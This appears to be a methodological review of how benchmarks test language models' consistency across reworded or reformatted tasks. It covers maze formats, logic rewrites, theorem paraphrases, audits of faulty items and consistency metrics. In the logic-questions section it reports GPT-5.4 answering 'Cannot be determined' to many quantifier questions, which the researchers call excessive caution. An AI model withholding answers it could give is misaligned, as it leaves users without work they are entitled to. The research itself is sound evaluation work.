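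The conversion can fail for other mazes. An open cell surrounded by walls would be visible in the grid but missing from the list. More commonly, walls may run between cells. Li and colleagues print a list for a 5 × 5 maze in which all 25 cells occur, but the neighbours (1,0) and (2,0) aren't connected. A grid with one character per cell can't show the wall between them. Adding characters for the gaps between cells makes the grid 9 × 9, and the instructions must then explain which characters count as cells.

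This check is worth automating for every item. The sample grid in Li and colleagues' paper has its exit in a corner with walls on both inner sides, so no path reaches it. The sample may only be meant to illustrate the layout, but it would have no right answer as a test item.

Scoring also has to account for the task's structure. Li and colleagues' mazes contained loops, so some may have had several shortest paths. A path counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. A model could therefore find one shortest path when given the maze as a list and a different one when given it as a grid, and look inconsistent even though both answers were right.

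*ComplexityWorld* (Pan, Li and Tang, 2026) presents a benchmark of 390 visual planning tasks. Each task starts as a hidden structured record. One program draws the record as a picture, and another accepts any answer that satisfies the record's constraints.

### Generating and checking versions

Generating versions from a common record is the safest method where the task allows it, because software can compare each version with the record. Pan and colleagues' tests reject images with missing objects or visible hints. The researchers also tested the programs that judge answers, which accepted all 113 known solutions and rejected 589 of 596 altered ones. The other seven were valid alternatives. Since the generators and the judging programs share code, a mistake in that code could still affect both.

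When a task is written in prose, people or language models must write the different versions and then judge whether they are equivalent. Fu and colleagues first had GPT-4 describe the figures in their science questions, but its descriptions often included reasoning that helped with the answer. One of the researchers therefore wrote the descriptions by hand. Gu and Chen checked their question families manually but did not measure whether independent checkers would agree.

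Zhang and colleagues checked rewrites in three stages: automatic rules to catch missing numbers or changed units, a review by GPT-4o, and human checks. Two annotators then agreed on whether a rewrite was legal in 95% of 240 cases. Agreement was weaker for rewrites that strip away surface detail (kappa 0.34). Illegal rewrites were rare in that group, which lowers kappa, but these judgements are probably also the hardest, since annotators have to decide which details don't matter.

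In FormInv, GPT-4o rewrote theorems under instructions to preserve their exact logical content. Computer proofs guarantee the original theorems but not the rewrites. Thomas and Thomas checked the rewrites with algebra software, fixed templates and human reviewers, but wrong versions still got through.

### Controls

A model that always says "yes" gives the same answer to every version of a task, so a test also needs some versions whose correct answer is different. For example, if the light is on, changing "Is the light on?" to "Is the light not on?" should change the answer from "yes" to "no". But English speakers also say "no" to agree with a negative question. Asking whether the statement "the light is not on" is true or false avoids this ambiguity.

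Versions that flip the answer work best alongside double negations, which add more negative words but should not change the answer. *LOGicalThought* (2025) includes a prompt for generating each kind, but both prompts contain the same template for a single negation. This could lead the language model to flip an answer that should have stayed the same.

Plain negations are often easy to spot. A harder control is a false sibling, a statement that looks almost the same as a true one but is false. For example, x² ≥ 0 is true for every real number, but x² > 0 is false when x = 0. Thomas and Thomas wrote a false sibling for each of 50 theorems by dropping a condition, widening the range of numbers, shifting a boundary or asserting a false converse. They gave a counterexample for each false sibling and checked 17 of the counterexamples by machine.

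With rewordings of both kinds, the set had 316 true and 350 false items. A model that always answered "true" would get a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on true and false items) of 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 93.2% and Claude Haiku 4.5 got 89.3%, so neither model was answering "true" to everything. This matters for FormInv's consistency scores, which are based mainly on true theorems.

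Rewrites that change only the surface wording serve as a control. Gu and Chen include versions in the passive voice, which should leave the logic unchanged. If a model handles these but fails on double negations, new wording alone can't explain the failure. If it fails on both, the logical operation may be irrelevant.

Two further checks take little effort. Repeating the original question unchanged shows how much a model's answers vary even when the wording stays the same. Thomas and Thomas found almost no variation with random sampling switched off. Removing the problem and leaving only the instructions shows whether a model can work out the solution from the format alone. When Pan and colleagues did this with Qwen3.7-Plus, it solved none of 234 tasks.

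### Using models to find bad versions

Thomas and Thomas also use the models themselves to look for faulty rewrites. Their audit flags a version if at least six of nine models, or three of four, get it wrong after getting the original right. A single model may fail on a fair rewrite, but when most of them fail, the rewrite is more likely to be at fault. A run costs less than $10.

The clearest errors involved connectives. One theorem is that if a number divides m and n, it also divides m + n. GPT-4o rewrote this to say that a number divides a sum "exactly when" it divides each part. That is false, since 2 divides 1 + 1 but doesn't divide 1. Models that correctly answered "false" were marked wrong. Human annotators found errors of this kind in 7 of 15 connective rewrites, all of which the audit had flagged. Without those seven, the average failure rate on connective rewrites fell from 22.2%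 to about 11%, so about half of the apparent inconsistency came from faulty rewrites.

The audit also caught all 11 faulty versions that Thomas and Thomas identified in the whole dataset. However, they had found these by inspecting the models' responses, so they were more likely to miss errors that did not affect any model's response.

They then applied the audit to MathCheck, a published benchmark of rewritten maths problems, using four models. It flagged 4 of 129 groups, which they describe as mislabelled. Removing these moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth:

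| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 95.3% (1st) | 98.4% (1st) |
| GPT-4o | 94.6% (2nd) | 95.2% (4th) |
| Claude Haiku | 93.8% (3rd) | 96.8% (2nd) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.0% (4th) | 96.0% (3rd) |

These percentages correspond to 123, 122, 121 and 120 groups out of 129, so each model differed from the next by one group. GPT-4o fell because it had given the expected answer in three of the four flagged groups, and the other models had not.

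The drop was justified only if those versions were really wrong. If they were merely hard, the audit penalised the one model that could solve them. In one group, the rewrite asked for the distance of a throw instead of how far it went beyond a limit, which looks like a different question. In another, the rewrite changed "0.5 hours" to "30 minutes", and all four models failed because they did not convert the units. From Thomas and Thomas's description, that looks more like a mistake by the models than a fault in the rewrite. A flag is a good reason for a person to read an item, but not enough reason to delete it.

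The audit also misses several kinds of error:

- A faulty version whose correct answer happens to match the answer key. In a separate test with deliberately planted errors, the audit caught all eight that changed the correct answer and missed the one that didn't.
- A faulty version that models read charitably. By hand, Thomas and Thomas found four bad MathCheck rewrites that the audit had passed. In one, "four times as old" had become "four times more than", which strictly means five times. The models still gave the expected answer.
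- A false version that most models wrongly believe. Several models accepted the claim that A = B whenever A ∩ B = A, although A may just be a smaller set inside B.
- A questionable original. One FormInv theorem says that √x ≥ 0 for every real x. This holds in Lean, the proof checker behind Mathlib, because Lean defines the square root of a negative number as zero. The prompt asked only for mathematical correctness. When Claude Sonnet rejected the reordered version, it contradicted its earlier answer, but by ordinary conventions the rejection was defensible.

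Adding more models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Thomas and Thomas calculate that if nine models each reject a bad version 87.5% of the time, and their errors are independent, at least six will reject it about 98% of the time. But they acknowledge elsewhere that language models' errors are correlated.

### Equal information, unequal difficulty

Even if every version passes every check, a model may still fail on one of them because it is harder. A critic could fairly object that such a failure is weak evidence about whether the model understands the problem.

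Long before language models, psychologists studied problem isomorphs, which are problems with the same underlying structure presented in different ways (Hayes and Simon, 1976; Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon, 1985). Zhang and colleagues summarise this research as showing that equivalent problems can differ substantially in difficulty. For example, a word problem can be harder than the same relations written as equations, because the reader also has to make sense of the story. Failing the word problem therefore doesn't show that a pupil can't do the algebra.

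Zhang and colleagues looked for the same effect in eight language models, using 1,064 problems in maths, logic and coding. Average accuracy was 56.0% on the original statements and 83.6% when a problem counted as solved if the model solved the original or any legal rewrite. Some of that gain comes from more attempts. GPT-4o-mini solved 43.7% of the problems at the first attempt and 54.8% in at least one of six attempts. It solved 60.3% when given the original and five free paraphrases, and 76.0% when given the original and a fixed set of the structured rewrites.

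Rewriting classification problems to spell out subgoals raised accuracy by 16.7 points, but rewriting them as a different type of task lowered it by 23.6 points.

These figures support the objection, but perhaps less strongly than they seem to, because some of the legal rewrites may have changed the task. In one example, the coding problem was to add a tuple to a list. GPT-4o-mini changed the existing list and failed the test, which required a new one. The rewrite was phrased as a question about what the list should look like afterwards, and the model passed. The new wording may have clarified the required output as well as presenting the task differently. In an example where rewriting hurt performance, the new version added details about the scenario.

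Images add a more obvious burden because the model has to read them before it can reason about them. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) reports that every model it examined turned a picture of a maze into a text grid and then searched the grid step by step. Failures came from mistakes in the grid, such as misplaced walls. Pan and colleagues measured how much reading pictures lowers scores by replacing each picture with a structured record of its contents. Qwen3.7-Plus's score rose from 37.6% to 78.2% and GPT-5.6-Sol's from 72.2% to 93.6%. A model that fails only on the picture may therefore reason well about the maze once it has the layout. Asking it to transcribe the picture first would show where the error occurred.

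The objection is strongest against the claim that a single model has no world model because it fails in one format. It has less force when comparing two models, since both face the same harder version. If model A keeps its answers and model B doesn't, they differ in behaviour, whatever made the version hard. But B may simply be the weaker model, and the original benchmark may have been too easy to show it. A large drop in B's accuracy in the new format suggests that the format is harder for B in general. If B scores equally well in both formats but gets different questions right, a general difference in difficulty can't explain the change.

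## Scoring consistency without measuring accuracy a second time

A model that correctly answers many questions but gets them wrong when they are reworded may understand the material unevenly, or it may make more mistakes than other models on everything. Several popular scores don't separate these two causes, so ranking models by consistency can largely reproduce their accuracy ranking.

### Three scores and a worked example

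Suppose each question in a set has several equivalent versions, including the original (canonical) wording. Let p be the share of a question's versions that a model answers correctly.

- Family consistency is the share of questions with p = 1. Thomas and Thomas, who built the FormInv benchmark of reworded theorems, call it the semantic consistency rate.
- The invariance gap of a question is √(p(1 − p)), and researchers usually average it over all questions. It is 0 if the model gets every version right or every version wrong, and 0.5, its maximum, if the model gets half of them right.
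- The conditional inconsistency rate (CIR) starts from the questions whose canonical version the model answers correctly. It is the share of these for which the model gets at least one other version wrong.

Suppose two models answer five questions in four versions each, with the canonical version first:

| Question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✗ ✓ |
| 2 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✗ ✓ ✓ |
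| 3 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ |
| 4 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ |
| 5 | ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ | ✗ ✓ ✓ ✓ |

Both models have an accuracy of 80%, whether we count all 20 answers or only the five canonical ones. The other scores are far apart:

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Family consistency | 4/5 = 80% | 1/5 = 20% |
| Mean invariance gap | 0 | (4 × 0.43 + 0)/5 ≈ 0.35 |
| CIR | 0/4 = 0% | 3/4 = 75% |

Family consistency always equals canonical accuracy times (1 − CIR), because a model gets every version right only if it gets the canonical one right and no rewording changes that result. For model B, that is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2.

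Model A's answers to question 5 are consistent but all wrong. Their invariance gap is 0, the same as for question 1, whereas family consistency counts them as a failure. This difference between the two measures matters most for weak models. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tested language models as judges of other models' answers and checked whether their verdicts stayed the same when the answers changed position. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict 80.9% of the time but was right both times in 61.0% of cases. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 96.9% and 95.3%.

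*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) probably contains a more extreme case. It reports results for 34 models on six benchmarks with four options per question. Four of the weakest models had the same accuracy as each other on every benchmark (22% on one, 25% on another), as we would expect if all four always picked the same option number. A consistency score that ignored correctness would rank these models at the top.

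Comparing total accuracy before and after rewording has a different weakness, because gains can cancel losses. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines prompt robustness as accuracy on reworded instructions divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Model B would score 1, since it answers 12 of its 15 rewordings correctly, or 80%, the same as its accuracy on the originals.

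Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency over repeated runs by averaging (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. Since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), the metric is 1 minus the rescaled squared invariance gap. It isn't fully independent of raw accuracy, although they describe their metrics that way. A model that succeeds in 95% of runs on average can't score below 0.81, while one that succeeds in half of them can score anything from 0 to 1.

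### Why small differences in accuracy grow

A question counts towards family consistency only if the model gets all k versions of it right. If the model has the same probability p of answering each version correctly, and its errors are independent, it gets all k right with probability pᵏ. Near p = 0.9 with k = 6, one extra percentage point of accuracy adds about 3.5 points of consistency, even if the model is no better at recognising that two wordings mean the same thing.

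Thomas and Thomas tested nine models, all since superseded, on 50 true theorems in 366 versions. The model had to answer "true" or "false". The table compares their results with what p⁶ would predict:

| Model | Accuracy | p⁶ | Family consistency | Mean invariance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.4% | 80% | 82% | 0.069 |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 70% | 82% | 0.070 |
| o4-mini | 96.4% | 80% | 80% | 0.076 |
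| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.0% | 74% | 80% | 0.084 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.3% | 70% | 78% | 0.087 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 93.0% | 65% | 78% | 0.088 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.2% | 66% | 74% | 0.107 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 55% | 66% | 0.135 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 40% | 50% | 0.194 |

DeepSeek V3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 differ by 10 points in accuracy and 32 in family consistency. That looks like a large difference that accuracy had hidden, but independent errors would have produced an even larger one, of about 40 points. (Six is the approximate k that Thomas and Thomas use. The item count implies about 7.3 versions per theorem, which would give predictions of 76% and 33%.)

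Thomas and Thomas examined this with a permutation test. They shuffled each model's right and wrong marks across all the items 10,000 times and recalculated family consistency each time. Shuffling preserves a model's accuracy but breaks any link between its errors and particular theorems. The expected spread between models in the shuffled data was 40.3 points, compared with the 32.0 observed, and they conclude that most of the spread follows arithmetically from the models' accuracy. The raw spread is therefore no reason to think that Haiku is less consistent than its accuracy implies.

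The test also showed that a model that fails on one version of a theorem is more likely than chance to fail on another. Actual family consistency was on average about 9 points higher than in the shuffled data, a significant difference (p < 0.01) for six of the eight models in this analysis. GPT-4o, for example, made more errors than DeepSeek V3, but each model's errors fell on nine theorems.

Clustering of this kind is weak evidence of how a model represents a theorem, because it will occur whenever some theorems are harder than others. It can also be much stronger than in FormInv. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions, with about nine versions of each problem from the maths benchmark GSM8K. GPT-4.1 answered 89.7% of those versions correctly. If its errors were independent, its family consistency would be about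 38%, but it was 70.0%.

Datasets show the same pattern as models. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) found that models were least robust on GPQA's expert-level questions and most robust on IMDB's film reviews, in line with their performance on each. Some of this must be arithmetic too, since a model that is nearly always right can rarely contradict itself.

The invariance gap has a similar problem. Across the nine FormInv models, its correlation with accuracy was −0.965. The formula explains most of this, because √(p(1 − p)) falls as p rises above 0.5, so the correlation is not strong evidence that changes of wording affect more accurate models less. Overall accuracy also limits the mean gap to about 0.19 for DeepSeek V3 and 0.35 for Haiku.

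Thomas and Thomas call the correlation algebraically inevitable, which is a slight overstatement, because models A and B above have equal accuracy but very different gaps. On 100 harder theorems, where accuracy ranged from 38% to 81%, the correlation was only −0.415 and not significant, which they attribute to the theorems' difficulty. The curve √(p(1 − p)) would also weaken the correlation, because it is nearly flat around p = 0.5 and falls as p decreases further.

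The invariance gap correlated about as strongly with scores on a test of factual recall (0.622) as with scores on a test of formal logic (0.625), although only the logic test should have depended on the skill in question. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation with logic to 0.335, which is not significant for nine models.

### Holding difficulty fixed

The CIR leaves out questions that a model gets wrong in their original wording. Thomas and Thomas also excluded rewordings that their audit had flagged as faulty. Each model still had its own set of questions, so for the main comparison they kept only the 43 theorems that every model had answered correctly in the original wording. Every model would score 100% on a benchmark of those 43 original statements. But DeepSeek V3 answered at least one rewording incorrectly for 2 of the theorems (4.7%), and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 18 (41.9%).

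Thomas and Thomas say that the pᵏ objection does not apply to this comparison. A weaker form still does, because a theorem counts as flipped if any one of about six rewordings fails. If errors were independent, failure rates of 0.8% and 8.7% per rewording would be enough to flip 4.7% and 41.9% of theorems. Counting theorems this way therefore widens the gap between the two models to 37 points, but it doesn't create the roughly tenfold ratio between them. The difference also appears in accuracy when the rewordings are included. Accuracy over all versions of the 43 theorems ranged from 87% to 97%.

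The result held on a larger set of 103 theorems, 84 of which every model answered correctly in canonical form. The CIR was 9.5% for DeepSeek V3 and 41.7% for Haiku. Thomas and Thomas call this set independent, but it contains the original 50 theorems. If the 43 shared theorems gave the same results as before, the 41 new ones added 6 flips for DeepSeek V3 and 17 for Haiku. The gap would then be smaller on the new theorems but still large.

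The flips might also reflect only small changes in probability. Thomas and Thomas ran most models at a sampling temperature of zero, where a model always gives its most probable answer. If the probability of "true" is 51% for one wording and 49% for another, the answer flips even though the probabilities have hardly changed. For a related reason, Miller (2024) advises in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In one example, a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across true-or-false questions. Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness within each question but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

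Thomas and Thomas therefore drew eight answers to every item at a temperature of 0.7. They counted a flip as systematic if at most a quarter of the answers to a reworded theorem were right. For Haiku, the systematic CIR was 35.4%, compared with 37.5% when they counted any flip. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 10.6% and 12.8%. Each difference is a single theorem, so almost all the flips were reproducible.

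| Model | CIR | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.4% | 22.9–50.0% |
| DeepSeek R1* | 18.4% | 8.2–30.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% | 2.1–19.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.6% | 2.1–21.3% |
| o4-mini* | 10.0% | 2.0–20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 2.1–17.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.2% | 2.0–16.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.0% | 0–10% |

*One answer per item, because the temperature of these models is not adjustable.

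Each model's rate is calculated on the theorems that model answered correctly. The six models in the middle can't be separated, and DeepSeek V3's interval overlaps with all of theirs. DeepSeek R1's interval reaches 30.6%, well inside Haiku's, although Thomas and Thomas write that Haiku's interval is separate from every other model's. A direct comparison of Haiku and R1 on the same theorems might still show a difference, because overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal.

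Haiku's high CIR may also partly reflect a bias against unusual wordings. All the theorems are true, so a model that tends to answer "false" when a statement sounds odd will look inconsistent. Thomas and Thomas calculated the same rate for the theorems' false siblings, counting cases where a model rejected the original false statement but accepted a rewording. The rate was 39.6% for Haiku and 12.8% for Sonnet on the true theorems, but 14.6% and 6.7% on the false siblings, so the gap between the models shrank from about 27 points to about 8. A test with only true statements would have overstated how differently the two models handle rewording in general.

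The CIR also still correlated with canonical accuracy (rank correlation −0.57, and −0.59 on the larger set). Models that knew more theorems tended to flip fewer of them, but with so few models, correlations of this size could be due to chance.

### Sample size, significance and types of change

A test with fewer questions can reliably detect only larger gaps. For a family consistency of about 75%, Thomas and Thomas give 95% confidence intervals of ±18 points with 20 theorems, ±12 with 50, ±8 with 100 and ±6 with 200. They recommend at least 100 theorems to detect gaps smaller than 15 points.

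Writing more versions of each question is no substitute for adding new questions, because a model's answers to versions of the same question are correlated. In Miller's example, MGSM has 250 maths problems translated into several languages, for 2,500 items in all. Treating the items as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while grouping the translations of each problem gave 1.62. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this correlation by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, when it estimates uncertainty.

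The number of rewordings per question also affects the score. If 2% of rewordings fail independently, the CIR is about 6% with three rewordings per question and 15% with eight, so rates from tests with different numbers of rewordings aren't comparable. The score also depends on how strict the criterion is. Among the GSM8K problems that GPT-4.1 solved in their original wording, Faghih and colleagues found at least one wrong answer for 25.9%, but a wrong majority answer for only 1.9%. Counting any wrong answer is better for detecting rare failures, while the majority answer is better for judging whether a model can usually solve the problem.

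When two models answer the same questions, a paired test is better than comparing their averages, because it removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. For right-or-wrong answers, a standard choice is McNemar's test. If model A alone passes b questions and model B alone passes c, then

χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. On the 43 shared theorems, Haiku had 18 flips and DeepSeek V3 had 2. If both of DeepSeek's were among Haiku's 18, χ² is 16²/16 = 16. If neither was, it is 16²/20 = 12.8. The difference is significant either way.

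However, Haiku and DeepSeek V3 were the extremes of a group of nine models, which form 36 pairs, and some pairs may look different by chance. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that corrects for this by adjusting the significance of all the pairs together. The difference between Haiku and DeepSeek V3 would remain significant even under a simple correction that multiplies its p-value by 36.

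Pairing isn't always possible with published results. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Faghih and colleagues report almost equal accuracy for GPT-4.1 (76.3%) and the reasoning version of Qwen-3 14B (76.1%), but family consistencies of 58.5% and 64.8%, respectively. The consistency figures cover 405 questions for one model and 293 for the other. If treated as separate samples, they differ by about 1.7 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

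Repeating each question can make a comparison more precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with accuracy near 50% must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. But repetition reduces only prediction noise. FormInv's eight samples per item show that a model's flips are reproducible on those theorems, but not that another 50 theorems would give the same rate.

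Finally, a tester has to choose which types of change to include and whether to combine them. No model in FormInv was best on all eight types, so the mix of types helps determine the ranking. When the rewording reversed a comparison (√x ≥ 0 became 0 ≤ √x), Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 16.7% of the time and GPT-4o never did. When the rewording unpacked a definition, GPT-4o failed 10.0% of the time and Sonnet 6.0%. Thomas and Thomas used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well the rankings for different types agreed. On the 50 theorems, τ ranged from 0.06 to 0.84. An average can also hide a single model's weakness on one type. In Gu and Chen's logic benchmark, GPT-5.4's family consistency was 100% on De Morgan's laws and 50% on nested negation.

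Reporting each type separately avoids these problems but leaves few items per type. The item counts in FormInv imply that Sonnet's 16.7% failure rate on reversed comparisons was two failures in 12 rewordings, and that GPT-4o's 10.0% and Sonnet's 6.0% were five and three failures in 50. The two models therefore switch rank between types on a difference of two answers each way. On the larger set, Sonnet's failure rate for reversed comparisons fell to 8.3%, or 2 in 24, so it made no errors on the 12 new comparisons.

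## What the tests find in models with near-equal scores

In Thomas and Thomas's test of reworded theorems, the CIR reliably separated only the best model from the worst. Other tests have found wider gaps between models with nearly equal scores. Some of these gaps reflect differences between the models, but others may come from the test items or the scoring.

### Logic questions

On Gu and Chen's benchmark, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4 each answered 346 of the 350 base questions correctly, and o4-mini answered 345. The three models differ much more when the score also includes the four rewrites of each question.

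| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | 98.9% | 98.9% | 98.6% |
| Family consistency | 60.3% | 86.6% | 96.9% |
| Contrapositive | 72.4% | 93.8% | 98.6% |
| Double negation | 84.6% | 93.1% | 98.0% |
| Single negation (answer flips) | 94.6% | 98.6% | 99.1% |
| Quantifier rewrite ("all", "some") | 90.0% | 91.7% | 90.0% |
| De Morgan's laws | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Passive voice | 98.7% | 98.7% | 99.7% |

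The figures for each type of rewrite probably show how often the model's answer to the rewrite fits its answer to the base question, whether or not both are right. Gu and Chen describe them as the share of families in which the model got both questions right. That can't be correct, because GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort scores 95.4% on double negation, which occurs in every family, but only 92.9% on the base questions.

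The gaps in family consistency are too large to be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini is about ±5 points. Base accuracy doesn't explain them. If every version had a 98.9% chance of a correct answer, and errors were independent, about 95% of families would be consistent. But GPT-5.4-mini did worse on the rewrites, where the table implies that about 12% of its answers did not fit its base answers. Independent errors at that rate would leave 0.88⁴ ≈ 60% of families consistent, almost exactly the observed figure. The simplest explanation is that GPT-5.4-mini is less accurate on questions with awkward negations and that the base questions were too easy to show it.

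Some of the rewrites also require a harder inference. In one base question, the model is given the rule that rain makes the ground wet and the fact that it is raining, and only has to apply the rule to conclude that the ground is wet. The contrapositive version turns the rule into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". The model then has to reason that dry ground would mean no rain, but it is raining, so the ground must be wet. GPT-5.4-mini's failures on such items could mean that it doesn't treat the two rules as equivalent, or just that it sometimes gets the extra step wrong.

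The passive-voice rewrites, which change only the wording, show that new wording is not GPT-5.4-mini's main problem. But rewording alone might account for most of Claude Sonnet 4's failures, because it scored almost as low on the passive voice (94.0%) as on contrapositives (92.8%) and double negations (93.1%).

More reasoning had mixed effects. High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency from 60.3% to 85.4%, although its base accuracy fell to 96.0%. GPT-5.4's family consistency stayed at 86.6%, but only because two large changes cancelled out. It rose from 50% to 94% on nested negation and fell from 92% to 20% on quantifiers. On the 250 quantifier questions, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times, and all 119 answers were wrong according to the answer key. Gu and Chen attribute this to excessive caution. Some of the answers might be defensible if the questions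 require inferring "some" from "all", because in modern logic that step is valid only if at least one thing of the kind described exists.

Excluding the quantifier questions, GPT-5.4's base accuracy is 99.7% with or without reasoning, but its family consistency falls from 97.7% with reasoning to 85.7% without it. Since one model's consistency can vary this much at equal base accuracy, a gap between two models is weak evidence that they store information differently. GPT-5.4 and o4-mini might differ mainly because o4-mini is built to reason before answering, while GPT-5.4 had reasoning switched off in the main comparison. Prompting GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini to think step by step made almost no difference.

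### Mazes as grids and lists

Li and colleagues changed the format of the problem instead of its logic. They generated 50 mazes at each size from 5×5 to 9×9, with the start and exit in opposite corners, and gave each maze to four models as a grid of characters or as a list of connections. One prompt asked only for the path, another asked the model to reason step by step first, and a third asked for an explanation afterwards. The prompts contained zero, three or five worked examples. These are the results for 5×5 mazes without examples:

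| Model | List, path only | Grid, path only | List, step by step | Grid, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 34% | 86% | 34% |
| GPT-5-mini | 32% | 32% | 30% | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 78% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 14% | 16% | 74% | 30% |

With step-by-step prompting, the models solved between 13 and 17 of the 50 grids, so they would have scored about the same on a benchmark made only of grids. On lists, they solved between 15 and 43. A score near 30% on 50 mazes has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the differences on grids could easily be due to chance, but GPT-5-mini's deficit on lists could not.

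Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely on format-specific methods and have no robust spatial world model, but the results are less clear. When the prompt asked only for the path, Gemini did much better on grids than on lists, whereas with step-by-step prompting it did better on lists. A fixed difference in how well it represents the two formats can't explain both results.

The scores on grids are also suspiciously similar. No combination of model, prompt and number of examples exceeded 38% on 5×5 grids, although the models came from four companies. The items or the scoring seem to have set this limit. As discussed earlier, the grids may hide some walls, and the scoring accepted only one path per maze. If these faults made most of the grids impossible to score correctly, the four models would tend to succeed on the same few. Comparing their results maze by maze would test this.

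Li and colleagues' other tasks give more reason to doubt that GPT-5-mini could find only 30% of the paths. In one, they gave the models mazes as lists and asked which of two places was closer to a third along the maze's paths. GPT-5-mini answered every question correctly for 5×5 mazes, and it's hard to see how it could do this if it could find so few paths. In the path-finding task, it may have found valid paths that differed from the reference or written them in a form that the scoring program rejected.

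Claude Haiku 4.5 had the opposite pattern, finding 78% of the paths but getting only 46–50% of the distance questions right, about what guessing would give. The distance prompt asked for "true" or "false" first and an explanation second, so Haiku may have needed to reason before answering, as it did when finding paths. DeepSeek-Chat got 50% on the first distance question and 84% when the same question was repeated at the end of the same prompt, so a change in format has to produce a large effect to stand out from this kind of variation.

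Some results look like data errors. When asked for the path only, Haiku scored 0% on lists at every size except 6×6, where it scored 28%. Li and colleagues report the same five figures with zero, three and five examples, which is very unlikely if these were separate runs.

The researchers acknowledge that they did not examine the models' activations, and that a model might encode a maze's structure without using it consistently. The results therefore show that GPT-5-mini clearly behaved differently from the other models on lists, but not whether it represented the mazes differently.

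### Puzzles where the answer and the rule come apart

A model can also give a wrong answer after finding the right rule, or a right answer from a rule that works only by coincidence. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for both cases in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees coloured grids before and after a transformation, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. The researchers presented 480 test grids both as images and as text, with a digit for each colour. They asked the models for the output grid and for the rule in words, then judged by hand whether each rule captured the concept the puzzle was meant to test.

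The table shows the results for models that could run Python code. (The rule figures for text combine Beger and colleagues' separate results for correct and incorrect grids.)

| Model | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Image: correct grid | Image: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

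On images, Claude and Gemini produced correct grids at almost the same rate, but Gemini stated the intended rule much more often. On text, Gemini was slightly more accurate than Claude but stated the intended rule less often. Grid accuracy alone doesn't show either difference. It also overstates o3's lead over Claude on text, since the two stated the intended rule equally often.

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead sorted the shapes by size, broke ties using the digits that represented their colours, and removed the first two. That rule fits all the examples, but the digits are arbitrary labels. The text version gives the colours a numerical order that the image lacks, and a model can use that order as a shortcut. Of o3's correct answers to the text puzzles, 27% came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's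 correct answers. The comparison is rough, because people saw the puzzles as images and 19% of their rules were too unclear to classify.

On images, much of the difficulty was in reading the grid, as with the picture tasks discussed earlier. Models mistook its dimensions, misplaced objects or confused colours, and Beger and colleagues found such errors in 49% of o3's answers, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. (An older comparison by Mitchell (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, also found that the version of GPT-4 that reads images did substantially worse than the text-only version.)

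A model's stated rule doesn't prove how it solved the puzzle, although in each setting the rules matched the models' own grids in more than 90% of cases. The rules also varied when Beger and colleagues ran a sample of text puzzles three times. Each model's rule fell into the same category every time for only about 55% of the puzzles. The overall share of rules in each category was stable, so comparing those shares is safer than interpreting a single answer.

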